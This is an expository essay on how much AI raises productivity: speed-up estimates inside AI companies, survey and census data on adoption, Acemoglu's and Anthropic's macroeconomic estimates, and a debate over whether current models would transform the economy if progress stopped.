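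People may also get better at using AI with practice. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites evidence that experienced Claude users succeed much more often than newcomers. If practice is the reason, training employees would get more out of the same model. But people who succeed early are more likely to keep using the tool, and newcomers may bring different tasks. A company could separate these explanations by training a random half of its new users and giving everyone the same model.

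### Speed-ups inside AI companies

AI companies have probably gone further than anyone in fitting agents into their work. In estimates from April 2026, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the engineering speed-up from AI at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by April. A speed-up of 1.6 times means that AI helps as much as if engineers did all their engineering work, including design and meetings, 1.6 times faster. Greenblatt thinks that if engineers instead estimated how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, the figure might be higher, at 3 to 20 times, because they have moved towards tasks that suit AI.

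He attributes the rise from 1.4 to 1.6 to more capable models, better tooling, wider use, and people learning to use the models and changing their work to suit them. He does not estimate how much each contributed, so the increase can't be counted as a gain from a fixed model. Both figures, like his other estimates, are informed guesses.

He put the effect on overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. A later post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, explains how a large gain in labour becomes a small gain in progress. Better algorithms need experiments as well as people, and experiments need computing power. Greenblatt assumes that the rate of progress in algorithms is proportional to

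(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

His revised guess for all technical labour at Anthropic, not just engineering, was 1.55 times. With computing power unchanged, algorithms then improve 1.55^0.55, or about 1.27, times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which AI assistance does not speed up in this calculation. Overall, AI progress is then (2/3 × 1.27) + 1/3, or about 1.18, times as fast.

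Anthropic had reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from a survey of its staff. By the same method, a gain of that size would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely and complained that Anthropic had not explained what the figure meant. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

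Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used records of code instead to estimate the gain. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding and AI speeds up nothing else, their total output under a standard economic model would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level. The result depends little on how easily coding can replace other research work.

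The calculation is much more sensitive to the value of the extra code. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the true increase in code is 4.4 times and the gain in output falls to about 2 times. Researchers may also write a lot of code that is barely useful. Allowing for such problems, Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times, well above Greenblatt's 1.55, though progress between April and July may explain part of the difference.

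The timing suggests that the model was a major cause. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff had Mythos Preview. Companies seldom reorganise their work enough in three months to explain such a rise, although Anthropic's tools and habits were probably changing too.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D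 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3 times, at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's staff also switched to stronger models during the year, so the acceleration doesn't measure how much faster a company would work if it kept one model and only reorganised around it.

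## How much of current AI is used, and what full adoption would add

Few organisations use AI as heavily as Anthropic does. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. These figures show how far adoption still has to go. To work out what further adoption would be worth, economists have to estimate how much work AI could speed up, and by how much.

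### Employees and businesses that use AI

Use is growing quickly from a low base. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put daily use at 10% in August 2025, and it reached 16% a year later. Use also varies by industry. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services used AI every day, compared with 8% to 17% in the other seven industries.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that by then about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Because larger businesses are more likely to use AI, the share of businesses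 using it understates the share of workers they employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

Changes to the survey question make the longer trend hard to interpret. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about any business function. In October 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which may cause another break in the trend.

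Many businesses that count as users don't use AI much. In the Census data, 57% of businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as sales. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

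### Heavy and typical ChatGPT users

OpenAI's January 2026 study tried to measure unused capability more directly. It counted reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working out an answer, for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all had the same tools. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many as the median subscriber. The gap per message was almost threefold, so heavy users probably also sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber, even without counting work in Codex.

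These ratios don't measure how much more the typical subscriber could achieve, because tokens count how much text the model processes, not the value of the result. If a new model needed half as many tokens for the same answers, everyone's count would halve and the ratio would still be 7.

Heavy users also do different work from light users. A programmer may have hard problems for the model all day, while a nurse may only need it to simplify a leaflet, and making seven times as many requests wouldn't make the nurse seven times as productive. When OpenAI compared countries, the widest gap was in coding, which suggests that differences in jobs explain part of the result. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already. Comparing the careers of heavy and light users would therefore exaggerate what AI had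 done for them.

OpenAI says its figures probably understate the overhang, because they leave out subscribers to its more expensive plan and programmers who connect to the models directly. But counting only Plus subscribers also distorts the comparison between countries. A $20 monthly fee is a larger share of income in a poor country, so subscribers there may be unusually keen users. That could be why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning.

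The company also makes money from AI use, and it released the study together with new services for governments. Osborne announced the services at an event held alongside the World Economic Forum.

The study's figures on tools are easier to interpret. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Their employers were already paying for the product, and people who have never tried a tool can hardly know whether it would help them. But some of those who had never tried data analysis may have no data to analyse, and the other 81% had tried it at least once. The figures suggest that some tools are neglected, but not that workers could become seven times as productive by using them.

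### Profits, pay and output so far

If companies were gaining a lot from AI, their profits should eventually reflect it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, which covered 1,719 people in May and June. Of those who used AI in their work, 80% said it had improved their productivity. But only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations had moved beyond trials. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant.

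Few companies can work out what their profit would have been without AI, so these answers are partly guesses. AI can also bring gains that don't show up in profit, for example when competition forces companies to pass savings on to customers. But in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives also reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the previous three years.

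In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including teachers, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, which don't depend on workers' opinions, and compared how both changed for workers who had and had not adopted chatbots. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1%.

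Productivity can rise without pay rising, because the employer may keep the gain or the worker may take it as an easier day. But the workers reported saving only about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week, so the main reason pay didn't change may be that there wasn't much gain to pass on. The records end in 2024, before most people had access to agents, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

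Two years later, the effect on the whole US economy was still hard to see. Federal Reserve staff concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI had so far added little to productivity growth. Growth had picked up, but probably for reasons that predated generative AI.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Economists often estimate the effect of wider adoption by multiplying three numbers:

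productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving on each.

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by what employers pay for them. He assumed that automating 23% of these would be profitable within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On those, he expected AI to save 27% of labour costs. Because labour is only a little over half of the cost of production, this lowers the total cost of the tasks by about 14.4%. The gain over ten years is therefore

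0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66%, which is less than 0.07% a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that many other academic economists expect far more.

The 23% is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to pay for a custom system with its own cameras and training data. Connecting a chatbot to a folder of documents usually costs much less. If companies automated every task that AI could affect and Acemoglu's other assumptions held, the gain would still be small, at 0.199 × 0.144, or 2.9% over ten years.

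The 27% saving is an average from two experiments, one on professional writing and the other the early customer-support study. Both used much weaker models than today's. Acemoglu also left out entirely new products and faster scientific research, so his estimate covers only what AI adds by making existing work cheaper.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put inputs from their own reading of the research into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. They also compared AI with past technological revolutions and estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

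### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) relied on records of real use rather than experiments. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%. Anthropic matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks in each occupation and weighted each task by its share of US wages. It counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

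Anthropic estimated that full adoption of the models of that time would raise US labour productivity, or output per worker, by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years. The matching estimate for TFP is 1.08% a year, about 16 times Acemoglu's. The table compares the inputs to the two estimates. Anthropic doesn't state the overall share of work affected, so the table gives the share that its result implies if every affected task takes 80% less time.

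| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected, by wages | 4.6% | About 11% (implied) |
| Time or labour cost saved on that work | 27% | About 80% |
| Number that enters the formula | 0.27 | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| Labour's share of costs | A little over half | 0.60 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | About 11% |

The larger share of work accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and the larger saving per task for a factor of 3. A further factor of 2 comes from Anthropic's use of a logarithm. Anthropic divides the time a task takes without AI by the time it takes with AI, which gives 5 for an 80% saving, and uses the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.61. This standard method assumes that people do more of a task when it becomes cheaper, so that the task keeps its share of total spending. The logarithm makes little difference to small savings, with 27% becoming 0.31, but it doubles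 the weight of an 80% saving.

The logarithm also makes the result very sensitive to time spent outside the chat. In one case, Claude estimated that a teacher had finished 4.5 hours (270 minutes) of curriculum work in 11 minutes. If the teacher then spent an hour checking and adapting the material, the time saved would fall from 96% to 74%, but the task's contribution to the national estimate would fall by more than half, from ln(270/11) = 3.2 to ln(270/71) = 1.3. Anthropic acknowledges it couldn't count such time.

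Claude's estimates of how long tasks take people without AI are reasonable but rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Nobody ran the same test on Claude's estimates of time with AI, although the estimated time saving depends just as much on them.

A check on one occupation suggests that 1.8% is too high. Software developers account for 19% of the total gain but earn only a little over 2% of US wages, based on Labor Department figures for May 2024. To produce that much of the gain, AI would have to make their entire job, including meetings, more than four times as fast. Newer models probably help more than those tested in workplace trials, but no experiment has measured a gain close to that across the whole job.

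If the true saving on the same tasks were 50%, the estimate would fall to about 0.8% a year, and with Acemoglu's 27% to about 0.35%. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a post by an AI consultancy, reports that Anthropic later reduced its own estimate to about 1.0% a year to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. The figure could also be too low, because Claude's conversations don't include every task that AI can do, and the calculation leaves out new inventions and better ways of organising a company.

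The ten-year period is also an assumption. The method estimates a total gain of about 20%, which works out to 1.8% a year over ten years. If adoption took five years, the same gain would add about 3.6% a year, and over twenty years it would add 0.9%. Once everyone had adopted the models, the extra growth would stop unless the models or the ways of using them improved. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over three years, or a little under 0.5% a year.

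### Tasks that AI doesn't speed up

Large savings on some tasks can add up to a modest gain for a whole job. Suppose AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The job then takes (1 − s) + s/k of its original time, so the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

times as fast. If 60% of a job becomes 5 times as fast, the new time is 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52, and the job becomes about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the other 40% would remain, and the job could become at most 2.5 times as fast. To make it 10 times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of it.

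Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who can write reports faster with AI but still has to travel to every house. Teachers used Claude to plan lessons, but not to keep order in class. As AI shortens some tasks, the others take up a growing share of the working day, and speeding up the shortened tasks further saves less and less time.

This formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, while Anthropic's logarithmic method assumes that they do more of whatever has become faster. For a job in which 60% of the work becomes 5 times as fast, the logarithmic method gives a gain of 5^0.6, or 2.6 times, compared with 1.9 times under this formula. If 11% of all work nationally became 5 times as fast and the mix stayed the same, output per worker would rise by about 10% in total, or 0.9% a year, half of Anthropic's figure. Which assumption fits better depends on the work. A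 software company may well find uses for five times as much code, but a firm needs only one set of annual accounts.

### Factory electrification and the productivity J-curve

People can also redesign the job itself, which neither formula captures. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used electric power to explain why this can take so long. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster in the decade that followed.

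In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft. That saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and move into a cheaper single-storey building. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to do this, so much of the change had to wait until new factories were built.

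Most companies seem to use AI the way those owners first used motors. In the Leeds example, an agent that explains the overspend in ten minutes saves the finance manager some time. An agent that checked every office's accounts each week might have detected in the spring that two sales teams had moved but their budget had not, and nobody would have needed the note. But somebody would have to give the agent access to all the accounts and decide who acts on its warnings. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6% of organisations with the largest profit effects had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing procedures. These organisations may simply be better run, so the redesign isn't necessarily the cause.

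Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall at first. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns ten of them for a year to write down procedures, clean up data and retrain colleagues. Its sales fall by 10% while its wage bill stays the same, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The statistics don't count the ten employees' work as output, even though it is a valuable investment. Later, when the new procedures raise sales, the statistics show the gain but not the investment that produced it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), named for the dip in measured productivity before it rises. They calculated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they counted the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software.

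The J-curve plausibly explains the weak results so far, but it could be used to explain almost any disappointing result, because a technology that will bring gains in ten years can look the same in its second year as one that never will. If companies are in the dip of the curve, those that reorganised earliest should recover first, and the share with large profit effects should grow. That share was about 6% in both McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, which is slight evidence against a quick recovery.

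### Reasons AI might spread faster

AI runs on computers and phones that people already own, so adopting it doesn't require new factories or a new power line to every office. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT grew from 1 million users in 2022 to more than 800 million a week by January 2026. Employees can start using AI before their company has a plan. New firms can organise their work around AI from the start, and Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger firms.

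AI can do some of the integration work itself. A coding agent can write the software that connects a company's ledger to its travel system, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Coding agents could remove much of the technical work, though the finance department would still have to agree to give access to its accounts.

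AI use at work is growing faster than factory electrification did in its early decades, when it took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50%. Daily use of AI at work rose by six percentage points in a year. At that rate, half of US employees would use it daily in about six more years, and sooner if growth accelerates, as it often does in the middle of a technology's spread. Businesses' plans have also been realistic. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026).

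But organisations can give people access to AI much faster than they can reorganise work around it. In August 2026, 49% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had introduced AI, but only 26% said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using it. About a fifth of respondents in McKinsey's survey also said running costs had limited their use of AI, a problem that could grow as companies move from short chats to agents that work for hours.

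## Would today's models be transformative if progress stopped?

Estimates of what full adoption would add usually hold a model's abilities fixed and vary how widely people use it. The extreme case is whether existing models would be enough to transform the economy if nobody ever produced a better one. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) includes a plateau at about today's level of ability among the plausible outcomes for 2030.

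### Details that decide the answer

People who disagree about this thought experiment are often imagining different versions of it, and the date of the stall matters a great deal. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and by November 2026 the best model completed 41.3%. Someone who thought in 2025 that a stall would leave the economy much as it was could reasonably think otherwise now.

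The answer also depends on which kind of progress stops. In the strictest version of the question, every model's weights stay fixed, and only harnesses and organisations can improve. A looser version lets companies fine-tune existing models on records of their own work. In the loosest version, only the training methods stay the same, and companies can keep training new models on new data.

The answer also depends on how many years people have to adapt and what counts as transformative. As a rough calculation, suppose white-collar workers earn 60% of all wages and wages are 60% of the cost of production, so white-collar pay is 36% of costs. If AI did a quarter of this work for free, the same output would need 9% fewer resources. If everyone whose time it saved found equally useful work, the economy could produce about 10% more (1/0.91 ≈ 1.10).

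| Share of white-collar work automated | Total gain in output | Extra growth per year, over 5 years | Extra growth per year, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 22% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 56% | 9.3% | 2.3% |

If the economy was already growing by about 2% a year, automating all white-collar work over five years would push annual growth into double digits during that period. Over twenty years, the same change would only about double the growth rate. In either case, the extra growth would then stop. The 56% gain equals about 23 years of growth at 2%, whereas output has kept rising for two centuries since the industrial revolution because technology kept improving. A frozen technology can hardly match that unless it also speeds up science and invention, which the calculation leaves out. But even the 10% gain in the first row is about 15 times what Acemoglu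 expects from AI over ten years.

Some economists doubt that growth will reach double digits soon even if AI keeps improving. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is more reasonable to expect. In a model of the US economy by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic's research institute, growth reaches 15% a year in an extreme scenario where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. If "transformative" means double-digit growth, AI would be much less likely to be transformative if progress stopped today.

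### The value of white-collar work

Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two researchers at Anthropic, made the best-known case that AI would still be transformative if progress stopped. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Bricken argued that AI would automate white-collar work within about five years even if progress stalled completely, because the work is so valuable and data on it is so easy to collect. Douglas agreed that automating it would be worthwhile even if companies had to teach the model every task separately.

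The economics favour adapting existing models to large occupations. Suppose 100,000 people do a job for $80,000 a year each, or $8 billion in total. If a company spent $1 billion on recordings of the work, examples by experts and extra training, the investment would pay for itself in a year if AI took over an eighth of the job, not counting the cost of running the AI.

Douglas explained that reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. He said a model that first learned from recordings of every office worker's screen in America could get much further into a long job. Its trainers could then reward simple final results, such as whether a website works and people like it, without judging every step.

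This is the loosest version of the thought experiment because it allows further training. Douglas claims that existing algorithms are good enough, given enough of the right data, but training on that data would produce models with new weights and skills. His forecast is therefore weak evidence about untapped ability in the models companies already have. It also depends on how much data each job requires, and Douglas acknowledged that nobody has shown that models can learn from as few examples as people do.

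### Learning on the job

In a June reply, Patel (2025) rejects the claim that if progress stopped, the models of the time would still do more to transform the economy than the internet did. He thinks less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. In his view, large companies are holding back because they have trouble getting humanlike work out of models, not because their managers are old-fashioned. They have this trouble mainly because models can't learn on the job as an employee does, an ability AI researchers call continual learning.

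Patel had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help write essays, all short tasks that involve only text. He rated the results 5 out of 10. A new employee might start at the same level but would improve by noticing what the audience likes. The model made no lasting progress, however much he changed its instructions.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. A model does adapt within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, its suggestions for the next one improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Even Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the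 summary it kept after compaction left out the reason for the change.

Patel's 25% figure is a guess, and his evidence comes mostly from one small business in 2025. The figure also refers to jobs, not tasks, so AI could do more than a quarter of white-collar tasks without eliminating a quarter of the jobs. He expects AI to automate many tasks.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives a better example of why data collection may not be enough. At a dinner, a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist's job includes many such small tasks, which change from day to day. In his view, people are valuable because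 they can do these tasks without anyone building a training programme for each one.

Such tasks are harder to automate profitably than a large occupation because the savings are smaller. If the biologist spends $5,000 worth of time a year on these slides and a custom model costs $50,000, the model would take ten years to pay for itself, and the laboratory may change its method long before then. Bricken and Douglas could be right about the tasks that thousands of people share, and Patel about the many small ones for which an employer still needs a person.

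### Notes, examples and fine-tuning

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that models stuck at about their 2025 level would still be transformational, though he notes that the word has no agreed definition. A model that can't learn on the job could still do the job well if a harness supplied what an employee would have learned. For example, if a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save such examples and insert them at the start of every session. A programmer could protect an improvement by adding a code comment that explains why the change was made.

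Mowshowitz also questions the saxophone comparison, because a developer can restart a model from the same state as often as necessary, give it far more notes than a student could read, and have it build tools. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. Even if he is right, writing that program would be a long engineering project, and Patel argues that ordinary jobs contain too many small skills for anyone to run such a project for each.

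Fine-tuning in layers could make some of this cheaper. A legal software company might train a model on legal work in general, then make a version for each country, and a large law firm could add a further layer for its own departments. Notes and search would only have to cover what was left. Few companies do this now because the next general model may overtake their version within months. If progress stopped, the investment would keep its value, so companies' small efforts today are a poor guide to what they would do in a stall. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about people, who need years of schooling and often more years at work before they earn their employer a profit, far longer than a hundred hours of adjusting prompts.

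Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay, including his doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But in a comment on the essay, Greenblatt disputed that fine-tuning differs in kind from human learning. People mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example. Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree, and thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems. Nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use product.

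He also thought that the inability to learn on the job was not what held models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, AI agents working alone couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours, usually because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. Neither more notes nor an ability to learn slowly from experience would fix confusion, which is a problem for both sides. Another commenter, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, expected models to learn on the job by the end of 2028 because AI would speed up AI research, but a stall would rule that out.

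In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that Claude Code users seldom complain that it is unfamiliar with their code. A new programmer may need six months to get to know a large program, whereas the model reads it into its context window. Amodei describes this as a weaker, shorter-term form of learning on the job, and estimates that a million tokens can hold days of human learning. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code itself records most of what a newcomer has to learn.

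The experiments on agents' memory support both of them. A note helped greatly when it held a fact the agent couldn't find elsewhere, but notes on how to solve problems helped much less. In the Leeds example, a file can record that two sales teams moved from York, but it is harder to write down how an experienced finance manager knows which office's explanations to trust. A company could record more of this knowledge than it does now, but it would have to keep paying people to notice it and write it down.

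### How far people have pushed older models

If progress stopped, people would have time to find out what existing models can do. Participants in a 2025 online debate disagreed about how much people would find. The post that started the debate argued that companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one. Most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after OpenAI released it. If this is still true of new models, safety tests will miss abilities that users discover later.

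One sceptic thought the elicitation gap had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now trains models to use the abilities they have. The sceptic suggested estimating the remaining gap by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do messier work as well as it does tasks similar to those in its training. Using vast amounts of computing might also produce results 6 to 12 months earlier than otherwise, but this would be somewhat impractical because the cost would be comparable to or higher than human wages.

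A gain of 6 to 12 months means much more when models are improving quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4.2% to 41.3% between February and November 2026, so a nine-month lead would have raised the score almost tenfold. But there is no sign that a harness could have achieved this with February's models. July's improved harness probably added a few points at most, and Poetiq's harness put Gemini 3 Pro only weeks ahead on ARC-AGI-2. Neither harness took years to develop, though, so both results may understate what is possible.

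Another participant asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match the current ones if people elicited their full capability. Testing this would be useful, but Aaron Scher points out that companies replace models too quickly for anyone to do it. He thinks the last model that people fully elicited was probably BERT, a language model from 2018, which thousands of researchers spent years adapting to different tasks.

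A commenter replying to Scher argued that a stall in AI progress could send talent and money into elicitation, just as chip manufacturers turned to chips with several processors only when the older way of making them faster stopped working. Scher finds it plausible that current models could automate almost all of today's AI research after a few years of work by thousands of independent teams. But he counts fine-tuning and other changes to the model as elicitation, so harnesses alone might achieve much less. Another commenter replied that researchers could estimate the limit of elicitation fairly well by extrapolating from existing trends, and that less direct evidence already gives some idea of it.

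### Slow adoption or missing ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, expect AI's economic effects to be slow even if models keep improving rapidly. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages: researchers develop an ability, companies build products around it, early users learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A better model doesn't make a committee approve a new procedure any faster, for example, so they expect most of these limits to remain however capable AI becomes.

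In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that transformative effects will take decades. He places a language model in the first stage of this process, a code editor that uses it in the second, and people making simple apps with it in the third. The fourth might bring extreme personalisation, with software that adapts to each user. On this view, a stall in AI progress would affect the next ten years less than most AI researchers would expect, because people and businesses would still be learning to use the abilities that models already had.

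The guide gives an example of how long even the product stage can take. Nearly a year after the first reasoning models came out, hardly anyone was using them in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a switch that chooses the type of model automatically, and use rose dramatically. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider the social effects of current abilities impossible to predict even three to five years ahead, and they do not promise that today's models would eventually transform the economy.

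Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for what models can't do. A skilled immigrant can start a new job almost at once, and an AI system should be even easier to take on, because it can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers can't be sure how good a new person will be, but they could copy an AI worker that had already done the job well. If models were as capable as people, Patel argues, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, and AI companies' revenue is about one ten-thousandth of that.

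That factor is too high. Patel put the wages of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year. Amodei gave Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $9 billion to $10 billion, so one company's revenue alone was only a few thousand times smaller than those wages. Revenue also measures what customers pay, which can be much less than the work is worth. If an agent does a $100 job for $2, replacing all such work would bring the AI company only 2% of the wages. Still, Patel's broader point holds, because companies would hardly leave such cheap labour unused for long if it could do whole jobs.

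The comparison with hiring also leaves out the contracts, training and supervision that companies have developed over generations, which a new employee fits into from the first day. An AI agent needs new rules about which files it can open and who is responsible for its mistakes. Amodei told Patel that start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies, although it is equally easy for any developer to install. A large company first has to complete legal and security checks, justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Since both kinds of company can use the same model, this delay is good evidence of an integration gap. But a delay of months or perhaps a few years can't by itself explain why the effects should take decades.

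Some obstacles are hard to classify as either slow adoption or a weakness in the technology. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose an agent pays 98% of invoices correctly but gives no sign of which 2% are wrong. A company that checks every invoice is responding sensibly to a weakness in the model or the harness, even though it may look slow to adopt AI.

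### If progress stopped now

The best-known answers to the thought experiment concern models that are now out of date, and some arguments against a transformation have weakened. By April 2026, Greenblatt had raised his estimate from three hours to about five for ordinary engineering at an AI company, and to months or even years for work that is easy to check. Patel had expected slow progress in computer use, because models had little data to learn from and had to work for hours before getting any feedback. But by February 2026, according to Amodei, scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

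Better models also make learning on the job less important for some tasks. In the February interview, Patel rated AI's choice of podcast clips at perhaps 7 out of 10, up from 5. He still hired people, because he could help them improve. But an employer has less reason to care about improvement if a model starts at 9, and much routine work needs only to be good enough. The objection remains strong where the standard depends on one employer's taste or on unwritten knowledge.

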